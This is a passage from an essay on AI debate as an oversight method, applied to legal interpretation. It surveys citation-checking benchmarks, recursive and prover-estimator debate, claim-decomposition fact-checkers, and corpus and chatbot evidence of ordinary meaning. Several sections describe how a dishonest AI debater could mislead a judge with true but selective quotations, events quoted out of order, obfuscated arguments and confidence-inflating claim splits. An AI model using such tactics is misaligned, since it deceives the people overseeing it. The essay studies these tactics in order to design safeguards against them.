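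Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, used citations from real court opinions and briefs, sometimes replacing the cited case with an unrelated one and sometimes changing only the page number. The models received the passage making the claim and the text of the cited page or case, and had to decide whether the citation supported the claim.

The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the unrelated cases, but only 37 to 61 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. They missed wrong pages because those pages discussed the right topic, even though they didn't support the claim. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning still missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions. When models were told to check the cited page more strictly, they caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026,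 which would probably do better.

People can disagree about whether a source supports a claim, so not every remaining error is a failure of the models. One claim in Demir and Canbaz's test described a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision gave only the number of the traffic law that the defendant had broken, and that law covers exactly this offence. Demir and Canbaz labelled the claim unsupported because the description didn't appear in the decision. A lawyer could fairly reply that the number identifies the offence, since anyone can look it up.

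Verma asked three legal analysts to label a small sample of citations without seeing the expected answers. Ten citations from each collection went to all three analysts, who all agreed on nine of the ten from court opinions and eight of the ten from briefs. Ten is too few to give a reliable rate, but these experienced people disagreed about some citations even though the errors came from swapping a case or a page number. Disagreement should be more common in debates about a contested precedent, because the two sides are often arguing about what the earlier case stands for.

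### Misleading with true quotations

A debater can use true statements to give a judge a false impression, which psychologists call paltering. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues found that paltering was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to lying outright. Those who paltered pointed out that their statements were true, but their counterparts felt deceived.

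One experiment suggests how much a rule against false statements would help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue to each participant for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Nearly all the theories were false. Belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points, while the model's ability to argue people out of a theory hardly changed.

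So the rule removed most of the harm and left honest persuasion largely intact, which is encouraging for verified quotations. But belief in the theories still rose. False statements could explain some of this rise, since an automated fact-check still rated 6 percent of the model's claims as false. The rest had to come from how the model selected and presented claims that were not clearly false. AI judges are vulnerable as well. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that language models often accept conclusions that do not follow from a set of true fragments.

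In the park dispute, suppose a court once had to decide whether the rule covered a broken tractor, and wrote, "A machine that cannot move is not a vehicle once its owner has removed the wheels for good." The debater who wants the memorial truck in the park quotes only "A machine that cannot move is not a vehicle". The case is real, the words match, the majority wrote them, and no later court has overruled the decision. The quotation even appears to support the claim. But the omitted half limits the statement to machines whose owners have removed the wheels for good, and the truck still has its wheels, so the case doesn't help this debater.

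The opposing debater can mislead by quoting events out of order. Suppose the council adopted the rule in May 1950, and its minutes for June record complaints about army trucks left on the grass. The debater quotes the complaints first and the adoption of the rule second, without dates. The judge concludes that the council was responding to parked trucks and must have meant the rule to cover them. Both quotations are accurate, but the complaints came too late to have caused the rule.

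Now suppose the complaints came in March, before the rule. The debater quotes both entries in the right order and with their dates, but never says that one led to the other. The judge may still assume that it did. Each quotation is accurate, so a program that checks them one at a time has nothing to flag.

### When the other side can put it right

Debate offers a remedy because the opponent can quote what the first debater left out. This should work well in the tractor case. The missing words come directly after the quoted ones, so they are easy to find, and once the judge sees them, little remains in dispute. Putting dates on quotations would deal with the reversed order just as easily.

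The remedy is weaker when the missing passage is elsewhere in a long record. Suppose the minutes for April 1950 show that the council had the army trucks towed away under an existing litter law. That would undercut the suggestion that the council passed the vehicle rule to get rid of the trucks. The opponent has to find this entry among decades of minutes, recognise why it matters and have enough space to quote it. Khan and colleagues found that honest debaters often failed to quote the best evidence even from a short story.

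Court rules also help an opponent correct a selective quotation. Under Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the court to hear any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness should be considered at the same time. The rule governs evidence rather than legal argument, but a debate could adopt a similar one, letting the opponent add the surrounding text immediately without using up its own quotation allowance. That matters when quotation limits are as tight as they were in Michael and colleagues' study.

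The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 also requires lawyers to disclose legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that they know to be directly adverse to their client, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. An AI debater trained only to win would have a strong incentive to read "directly adverse" narrowly, and it would be difficult to prove what the debater knew. It may be safer to have a separate model, whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict, search the record for passages against each side.

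All these remedies give the judge more text. They help when the missing text would change the mind of anyone who read it. If the April minutes don't include anything about the trucks, there is no missing passage to supply. One lawyer will think that complaints in March are good evidence of what the council meant in May. Another will reply that the council wrote the rule, not the residents who complained, and a strict textualist won't want to look at the minutes.

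Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether a quotation leaves out anything important. A debater who quotes the Second Amendment as protecting "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms" has left out its opening words about a well-regulated militia. The omission seriously distorts the text if those words limit the right, but is harmless if they only announce a purpose. A completeness rule would make the debater quote the whole sentence, but the two sides could still disagree about what it means, as the Supreme Court justices did in 2008.

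## Can a dispute be broken into claims that are checked one at a time?

A quotation is usually only one piece of a legal argument. To show that the memorial truck may stand in the park, a debater might have to establish what the rule says, why the council adopted it, what courts did with similar rules, and how these points combine. A judge with limited time can't examine all of that, and recursive debate tries to make it unnecessary. One debater splits a claim into sub-claims, the smaller claims it depends on, and the opponent attacks one of them. As in the prime-counting example, the debaters keep splitting the disputed part until one small step is left for the judge to check, and whoever wins that step wins the debate.

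### Rules for splitting an argument

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how they arrived at such rules at OpenAI. They had people debate physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. At first the debates had little structure. A dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend to misunderstand it or ask a new one, and even motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer.

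Under the stricter rules, each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and then lists objections to the other side's argument. The other side must concede or challenge each objection. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge concentrates on the final round.

Splitting a dispute into claims made ambiguity a bigger problem, because debaters could change what they had meant. Suppose a debater says the truck is not a vehicle because a vehicle is "something that carries people". The opponent points out that the truck could still carry people, and the debater replies that they meant a machine in working order. Barnes and colleagues deal with this through cross-examination. The opponent can question a copy of the debater from just after the original statement, for example by asking whether a car with a dead battery is a vehicle. The copy doesn't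 know how the debate continued, so it can't choose a definition to suit the later arguments. A debater who keeps shifting the meaning will probably give inconsistent answers, which the opponent can quote to the judge. This is easy with AI debaters, which can be copied, but Barnes and colleagues could only approximate it with people.

The team looked for questions whose one right answer would be clear to anyone who understood the problem. They rejected several promising puzzles because, while preparing the dishonest side, they noticed that the wording left something unspecified and that a reasonable case existed for a different answer. A contested statute would be unsuitable for the same reason.

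### Thirteen bits from a thousand gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little of a recursive debate the judge can read and still decide correctly, for questions that a computer could in principle answer. They treat a question as a function that takes a string of bits (zeros and ones) and returns a single bit, 1 for yes or 0 for no. A circuit computes the function through a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate returns 1 if at least one input is 1.

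The debate query complexity of a function is the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide the debate correctly. If a circuit with s gates computes the function, this number is at most log₂(s) + 3. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the judge needs to inspect at most 10 + 3 = 13 bits.

To see why, suppose the right answer is yes and the first debater claims it is no. This debater has to write down the output of all 1,024 gates, with a 0 at the final one. If every output followed from its gate's inputs, the final output would be 1, the right answer. So at least one output doesn't follow, and the opponent names its gate using ten bits, which is enough to number all 1,024. The judge reads those bits, the gate's two inputs and the output written for it, and checks whether the gate, an AND or an OR, would turn those inputs into that output. If the first debater has been honest, every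 gate passes this check, and the opponent loses whichever one they name.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this cross-examination, but here the opponent points to one step of a written calculation instead of questioning a copy of a debater. Each doubling of the circuit's size adds one bit to what the judge reads, so the judge reads only 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. This reduces only the judge's work. The first debater still writes out about a million bits, and the opponent has to find the wrong one among them. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list more realistic debaters as an open problem.

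### The same argument applied to the park

In the proof, the function is fixed in advance, and the debaters and the judge all know both the function and the layout of the circuit. The judge uses the layout to tell what a gate should do. But people in a legal dispute may disagree about which function they are computing.

Suppose both sides in the park dispute agree that the truck is a vehicle, that the pedestal is in the park, and that the truck endangers nobody. One debater says the rule bans anything that is a vehicle AND in the park. The other says it bans anything that is a vehicle AND in the park AND dangerous to people on foot. The first calculation gives 1, a ban, and the second gives 0, no ban. Neither debater can point to a wrong gate in the other's calculation, because both have worked out every gate correctly and disagree only about whether the circuit should have another gate.

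They could try to agree on a larger circuit that contains the disagreement. Let a new input M be 1 if a rule's purpose may narrow its wording and 0 if it may not. Both sides can now accept this formula:

banned = vehicle AND in the park AND (dangerous OR NOT M)

Given the facts they agree on, the answer depends entirely on M. This is useful because the judge can ignore every other question. But the judge must still supply the value of M, since the calculation doesn't determine it. As Coan and Surden's law of conservation of judgment predicted, the value choice has moved from the shape of the circuit to one of its inputs.

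The proof also assumes that the judge can determine the answer to the last step. For a logic gate, a table with four rows gives the answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which analyses a single AI system answering a person's challenges, explicitly excludes statements that have no definite truth value. It also notes that some formal work on debate lets the human's answer define what is correct, but then the result of a legal debate would again depend on who is judging.

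### Twenty checks by one judge

If a legal argument does consist of checkable claims, the judge could ignore the debaters and check them all, but even a small error rate per claim makes a mistake likely when there are many claims. If an argument depends on all 20 of its sub-claims, and the judge is right about each one 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the judge would have to be right about each sub-claim 99.7 percent of the time.

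Most of these failures are rejections of good arguments. If all 20 sub-claims are true, the judge still rejects the argument 64 percent of the time, because wrongly rejecting any one of them is enough. If exactly one is false, the judge approves the argument only about 2 percent of the time, because that requires missing the false one and judging the other 19 correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* makes the general point that each added check guards against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to be rejected.

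In a recursive debate, the judge checks only the sub-claim that the opponent attacks. A sound argument survives 95 percent of the time. An argument with one false sub-claim fails 95 percent of the time if the opponent attacks that sub-claim. If the opponent picks at random, the flawed argument fails only 9.5 percent of the time, and half of those failures come from the judge wrongly rejecting a true sub-claim. The advantage of this method therefore depends on the opponent knowing where the mistake is.

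The 36 percent figure also holds only if the errors are independent. A judge who misunderstands one legal term may misjudge every sub-claim that contains it. Giving each sub-claim to a different judge does not solve the problem. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2020, described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

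### When neither debater can find the mistake

Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could make an argument too large for the opponent to search. The opponent might be certain that it contained a mistake but unable to say where. This problem came up in debates between people, and Barnes and Christiano named it the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how a dishonest debater can hide a false claim among true ones. The debaters are given a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both of them that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and that number into ranges, and claims of each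 range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which, so probably attacks a true one and loses.

In a legal version, a debater might claim that no court has ever allowed a monument under a rule like the town's, then split this into a separate claim for each state and decade. The opponent has good reason to think that some trial court has allowed one, but most trial court rulings never reach a searchable database. The opponent therefore doesn't know which sub-claim to attack, even though each can be checked in principle.

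In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the two repeat the process on that sub-claim. After each split, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what the probabilities for its parts imply. The prover gains points by correctly predicting the direction of any inconsistency and loses them by getting it wrong. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimates.

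Suppose one of 20 sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can reject the main claim without contradiction by estimating that exactly one sub-claim is false and giving each a 95 percent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which the estimate is only five percentage points too low. If the prover hides the mistake among 20 smaller claims in the next round, the error shrinks to a quarter of a percentage point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument.

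Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee for each side. A dishonest prover can't do well on average against the best estimator, even when the mistake is impossible to find. That estimator needs computing effort comparable to the prover's, and the effort grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a round, so a real debate would need to keep that number small. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can answer the sub-claims correctly and its argument is stable. Both guarantees concern the rewards used in training, so they don't ensure that the judge will reach the right verdict in every debate.

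Stability means that small errors about the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, for some small number ρ. In the paper's example, a drug works according to two thirds of the published studies. To overturn that majority, a critic must discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 20 necessary sub-claims, a single error overturns the conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong 5 percent of the time and no two are ever wrong at once, the errors overturn the conclusion every time, so ρ is 20.

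The difference affects how many debates are needed before training gives a useful signal. That number grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds, it is on the order of 64 when ρ is 4 and 8,000 when ρ is 20, and the larger figure is no better than attacking sub-claims at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect legal arguments to be stable, like those in empirical science, because both draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is plausible for a question such as who drove a car, where several witnesses may agree, but less so for the meaning of a statute. A person often has to satisfy every condition in a provision, and one controlling precedent can defeat ten other arguments. Ten decisions on the same side may also count for less than they seem to, because nine may just follow the first. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which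 summarises the protocol for other researchers, raises the open question of whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are really independent.

Barnes replied to that summary that she admired the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also pointed out that the stability condition excluded arguments in which every step has to be right. The paper has since corrected an error in its definition of stability, and the new definition no longer excludes such arguments outright, but the figures above show that they gain little. Shortly before the protocol appeared, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had listed a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input among the things debate needs.

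### How the split changes the verdict

Automated fact-checkers already split texts into separate claims, which gives some idea of how well this would work in a debate. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) uses a language model to divide a text into "atomic" facts, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) checks the facts by web search instead. *Integrative Decoding* (2024), which splits text the way SAFE does, gives the example "Harry was born in London in 1980", which contains two atomic facts, one about the place and one about the year.

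Researchers have never agreed on what makes a claim atomic, according to *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024). The paper's definition requires each claim to make sense out of context and not be a subjective opinion. A tool that follows this definition would either drop the statement that a rule's purpose may narrow its wording or treat that statement as a fact.

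Current models usually split ordinary text into claims competently. *VetScore* (2026), which deals with answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11. Correcting them changed the final scores very little. The most common problem, found in five cases, was a slight change of meaning. Such a change may be harmless in veterinary advice, but lawyers can spend years arguing over small differences in meaning.

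Splitting a long claim helps when most of it is true. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that a model judging a claim as a whole may accept it even if the evidence strongly supports two parts and contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same mistake where its own system had failed to split a claim.

The overall benefit is much less certain. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it checked atomic facts instead of whole claims, at two to four times the cost. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation. They split 399 rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims, and people marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original rumours.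 Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to true and false rumours, depended on what it received:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated after each | 0.59 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Sub-claims with a model's own labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
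| Sub-claims with a model's own labels, and all the evidence repeated after each | 0.43 |

The rise from 0.56 to 0.59 was too small to rule out chance. Splitting helped when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but it seriously hurt performance when the labels were unreliable and the evidence came in one block. A legal debate should therefore attach each verified quotation to the sub-claim it supports. Akhter and colleagues also conclude that labelling a sub-claim "unverified" does less harm than labelling it wrongly. The score of 0.63 shows that the model was still often wrong about the whole claim even when it had the correct label for whether the evidence supported each part.

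One difficulty is deciding how to combine the results for each sub-claim. Suppose a source supports 19 of 20 sub-claims and contradicts one. FActScore would give the text 95 percent, and a majority vote would accept it. *CREDENCE* describes a stricter rule, under which one contradicted sub-claim refutes the whole. In law, the choice between these rules is a legal question. Some statutes list conditions that must all hold, while others list factors for a court to weigh, and lawyers sometimes disagree about which kind of list they are reading.

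A debater who chooses how to split a dispute into claims could also use the split to make the judge overconfident. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trained a system to split claims in the way that made a checking model most confident. On one of its two datasets, confidence rose substantially but accuracy hardly improved. Barnes and colleagues saw people do something similar in the physics debates, where the dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

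### What a list of claims leaves out

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether checking claims one at a time can catch a misleading account made of true claims. They took summaries of books and television episodes, shuffled the events, and had a model write each new sequence as a smooth story. Every event had happened in the source, but the story now suggested different causes. They then tested whether checkers would score the faithful summaries above the misleading ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. FActScore, which checks claims one at a time, got 50.45 running on GPT-4o-mini. The same model got 64.23 when it compared the whole texts.

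Both scores are poor. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but a stronger model wouldn't fix the one-by-one method, which never checks the order of events. Zheng and colleagues improved the results by checking the sequence of events as well as the events. A debate could do the same by requiring debaters to state any implied causal link between events as a separate sub-claim, which the opponent could challenge.

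Splitting a dispute into separate claims can also remove conditions. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions among AI models, found that when caveats and conditional links drop out, the remaining facts can mislead even if there are plenty of them. Statutes often use words such as "unless" and "provided that". Suppose "the council may allow a monument, provided that it has no engine" is split into one claim about monuments and another about engines. The judge couldn't tell from either claim that the permission depends on the monument having no engine.

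*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees that splitting a claim into parts will preserve its truth. It adds that a split could preserve truth and still change what a reader would infer. The survey's assessment of arithmetic is more favorable. One system that checks financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. Filing deadlines, tax thresholds and vote counts should suit this kind of checking.

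Weight is harder to preserve. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) studied how formalistic the two Czech supreme courts are, meaning how closely they stick to the wording of rules. A formalistic court would dismiss an appeal filed one day after a 15-day deadline, even if the lawyer was in hospital. The researchers split 272 decisions into 9,183 paragraphs, and at least two trained law students labelled the arguments in each decision. The table shows how far the students agreed in the two parts of the work, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce and 0.8 is the usual standard. The park examples are invented.

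| Type of argument | Example from the park dispute | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases | A court allowed an old tram in another park | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | A leading commentary limits such rules to working machines | 0.94, 0.90 |
| History | The council's minutes show what it was worried about | 0.68, 0.80 |
| Principles and values | A town should be free to honour its dead | 0.76, 0.65 |
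| Purpose | The rule protects people on foot, and a fixed truck can't hit them | 0.63, 0.65 |
| Wording | A truck is a "vehicle" | 0.54, 0.28 |
| Other parts of the law | The town's parking rules use "vehicle" for anything with wheels | 0.35, 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | Other people will want to leave old trucks there | 0.20, 0.21 |

The students agreed most about earlier cases and scholarship, where a paragraph usually contains a citation. They agreed much less about whether a paragraph argued from wording or from consequences. Koref and colleagues tried better definitions, more examples and flowcharts, but these helped only modestly. They concluded that most of the disagreements were reasonable and that the concepts themselves are imprecise. An automatic tool trained on such labels would have the same uncertainty, so a debate shouldn't treat the type of an argument as a checkable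 claim.

Even when every argument in a decision is labeled correctly, adding up the labels can misclassify the decision. In pilot work by Koref and colleagues, some decisions consisted mostly of formalistic arguments, but annotators who read them as a whole judged them not to be formalistic. Sometimes a single legal principle had settled the case, while many references to the statute's text were peripheral. The researchers therefore also had the students give each decision an overall label.

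The rules of Barnes and colleagues leave some room for this kind of judgement, because a debater may object to an argument's overall structure as well as to a particular claim. A debater who thinks the purpose of the park rule matters most can say that the opponent has made true statements but given that purpose too little weight. But the judge can't settle that objection by checking any one of the statements.

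## How far can the wording of a law and the usage of its words be checked?

Much of the argument about the memorial truck will concern the word "vehicle". A debater who says that the truck is a vehicle "in the ordinary sense" could be making a claim about the rule's text, a dictionary's definition, how often people use the word that way, or what an ordinary reader would take the rule to ban. People who disagree about the truck could still agree on how to check each of these claims, but every check requires a choice that the procedure doesn't determine.

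| Claim about | Example from the park dispute | How to settle it | Where a choice enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enacted text | The rule bans "vehicles" and doesn't define the word | Read the official text and any definitions in it | Which other documents belong to the law |
| A dictionary definition | A certain dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of transport | Look up the entry | Which dictionary, edition and sense to use |
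| Frequency of use | People rarely use "vehicle" for a machine that can't move | Count uses in a fixed collection of texts | Which texts to search and how to sort unclear uses |
| An ordinary reader's understanding | Most residents would take the rule to ban the memorial | Show the rule and the facts to a sample of residents | Whom to ask, what to tell them and how large a majority is enough |

### The text and the dictionary

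Before consulting a dictionary, debaters should check whether another part of the text settles the question. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a homeowner had sued a landscaper for negligently installing a trampoline. The landscaper's insurance policy covered "landscaping" without defining it, and the insurer refused to defend him. As Scher (2025) explains in *Beyond Words*, the federal appeals court didn't have to decide what the word meant. The landscaper had said in his insurance application that his work didn't include recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the contract. A debater could have won with a verified quotation of that statement and a citation to Alabama law.

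One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, still tried to define "landscaping" in a concurring opinion, which a judge writes to add reasons while agreeing with the result. Webster's dictionary limited the word to natural features, and Oxford's required an aesthetic purpose. Newsom thought the first definition wrongly excluded walkways and accent lights, and the second wrongly excluded regrading a yard. Anyone can look up both definitions, but looking them up doesn't show which one should govern an insurance policy.

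Scher also describes "dictionary shopping", in which judges pick a definition that suits the reading they prefer and give little explanation. Debaters could agree on a list of dictionaries before looking anything up, but they would still have to choose among the senses within an entry. The order of the senses is a poor guide, because some dictionaries, including the *Oxford English Dictionary*, list the oldest sense first rather than the most common.

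### Counting uses of "carry"

That order mattered in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998). A federal statute imposes a mandatory five-year prison term on anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during a drug trafficking crime. Police found a handgun locked in the glove compartment of the truck Frank Muscarello was using to transport marijuana for sale. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that he had carried the gun. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion relied partly on dictionaries whose first definition of "carry" includes moving something in a vehicle. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent relied on a legal dictionary that defines carrying weapons as having them on one's person or in one's clothing.

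Breyer also searched newspaper databases for sentences containing forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon". He found thousands, and a random sample suggested that perhaps more than a third were about carrying guns in a car. Ginsburg asked what "carry" had meant in the other two thirds, and added that newspapers also use "transport" for guns in cars.

Breyer's search had a more basic flaw, because it found only sentences that mentioned a vehicle. Suppose a newspaper archive has 1,000 sentences about carrying guns, 900 of them about guns on the person and 100 about guns in cars. If 90 of the car sentences mention a vehicle but only 45 of the others do, the search would find 135 sentences. Two thirds would be about guns in cars, although only a tenth of the original 1,000 are.

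Corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text called corpora, offers a better way to count. In *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021), Lee and Mouritsen recall that they first proposed it for legal interpretation about a decade earlier, in a student article and then in a judicial opinion (Lee was a justice of the Utah Supreme Court). They thought it could make up for the weaknesses of dictionaries and judges' intuitions, and they later made the case at length in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018).

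Law Weekly's *Corpus Linguistics and Legal Interpretation* describes how to apply the method to *Muscarello*. A researcher searches for every form of "carry" within a certain distance of words such as "firearm" or "gun", without requiring the sentence to mention a vehicle. The researcher then reads the sentences and counts how many use each sense. "Have on one's person" is overwhelmingly more common than "transport in a vehicle". Researchers have also used the method on older texts, for example to study "bear arms" in the Second Amendment.

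Anyone can repeat a corpus search if the researcher publishes the corpus, search terms and sample. Sorting the results by sense takes more judgement. A gun in a handbag on the passenger seat could count as on the person or in the car, and many sentences don't say where the gun was. In a debate, two people who don't know which result helps which side could sort the same sentences separately and report how often they agreed. The debaters should also agree on the search terms and the definition of each sense before seeing any results.

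They also need a chance to challenge the count. In *State v. Rasabout* (2015), Lee ran his own corpus search, and the court's majority objected that this was unfair to the parties, who had not raised it. Gries and Slocum (2017) doubt that judges will become proficient at corpus linguistics and suggest they hear expert testimony instead. AI debaters could rerun a search within minutes and show the judge how the result changes with different terms.

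Even a count that both sides accepted would not have settled *Muscarello*. Breyer argued that having a gun in a car was an ordinary use of "carry", and a use can be ordinary without being the most common. Ginsburg's question about the other two thirds matters only if the more common use deserves more weight, and neither the statute nor the corpus settles whether it does.

Frequency also depends on what people have reason to write about. Newspapers may report more often on people who walk around with guns than on people who drive with them, even if every reader would call both "carrying". In the park dispute, a corpus might contain no example of anyone calling a truck on a pedestal a vehicle, because journalists usually write "truck" when they mean a truck, and few mention one on a pedestal. The debater who wants the memorial could present this absence as evidence that the truck isn't a vehicle.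 Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, calls this inference the nonappearance fallacy.

### Asking ordinary readers

Tobia tested whether dictionaries and corpora lead people to the judgements they would make without them. Some participants decided directly whether things such as an airplane or a bicycle were vehicles. Others decided from a dictionary definition or from the kind of usage data a corpus search produces. Tobia repeated this with other words, and the participants included law students and judges as well as members of the public.

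Neither dictionaries nor usage data reliably matched the direct judgements, and the two differed sharply from each other. Dictionary definitions tend to be broad, so people who relied on them counted more things as covered by a word. Usage data led people towards typical examples, such as cars. A debater who wants a word to cover an unusual case therefore has a reason to cite a dictionary, and the opponent has a reason to cite a corpus. Each could report accurate evidence and still mislead a judge about how people understand the word.

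The most direct method is to ask people what they think the provision means. During oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid*, Chief Justice John Roberts said that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning. Waldon and colleagues ran a similar survey on insurance disputes, using 138 short scenarios to ask more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States whether a policy covered a loss. In one scenario, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. Only 17 percent of readers thought the policy covered this.

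The percentage is a fact about the people who answered, and another researcher could check it with a new sample. But each scenario had only about 30 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, so a result of 60 to 40 could easily come from an evenly split population. Polling about 1,000 people would cut the margin to about three points, but it wouldn't show whether 55 percent is enough to call a reading the ordinary one.

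The survey's designers also have to decide what to ask. Residents might answer differently if they are told only that the council wants to put a truck in the park than if they are also told that the truck is a memorial fixed to a pedestal. It also matters whether they know that the word "vehicle" comes from a law. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* uses surveys of lay readers to argue for presuming that the words of a law have their legal meaning. If that is right, a poll about "vehicle" in everyday conversation could misrepresent how the same people would read the park rule.

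### Asking a language model

Surveys are slow and expensive, while a chatbot answers in seconds. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". It said the word means altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths and fences. This matched his intuition better than the dictionaries had. He argued that language models might predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from many kinds of writing, from dissertations to gossip magazines.

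In *United States v. Deleon*, also in 2024, Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each about the phrase "physically restrained". The definitions varied slightly but always required bodily contact or a physical device. The defendant had only pointed a gun at a cashier. The court held that this was physical restraint under the sentencing guidelines, and Newsom agreed with the result despite the chatbots' definitions.

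In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) doubt his reasoning about training data. They think a model asked for a definition probably draws on what people write about language, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions, rather than on how they use the word. If so, ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" is closer to a dictionary entry than to a corpus count, but nobody can look up where it came from.

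They tested 15 models on the 138 insurance scenarios, asking about each one in nine ways. One version asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about coverage. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model reached both conclusions at least once. GPT-4, the most consistent model, reached the same conclusion in at least eight of the nine versions for 68 of the 138 scenarios.

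Some of the wordings were harder than anything a judge would ask. One asked whether the model disagreed that the policyholder was not covered, which can confuse people too. Even when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four wordings that caused the most reversals, the remaining answers were unanimous only 33 percent of the time. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the simplest question.

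The models also differed from human readers. GPT-4 came closest, matching the majority in 83 percent of scenarios. That figure overstates its agreement, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61 percent of the time. Small samples of readers may explain some of the mismatches, but probably not the one in the bathtub scenario, where GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage and only 17 percent of readers agreed.

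Most of these models had little training beyond learning from text and learning to follow instructions. Purushothama and colleagues chose them to test Newsom's assumption that exposure to a lot of text is enough. They also report follow-up work by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 was fairly stable across wordings when it reasoned before answering, but still matched human readers poorly. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and newer ones may match human readers better. Stable answers alone wouldn't show this, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

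### The dispute over using models as evidence

Grimmelmann and colleagues distinguish a reliability gap, where small changes to a prompt or a setting reverse the answer, from an epistemic gap, where nobody has shown that the method measures what it is supposed to measure. They compare the epistemic gap to finding the sun's surface temperature by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. However large the survey, it would measure only what those people believe. They also argue that no experiment can show that a model's legal interpretations are correct, because there is no accessible ground truth for legal meaning.

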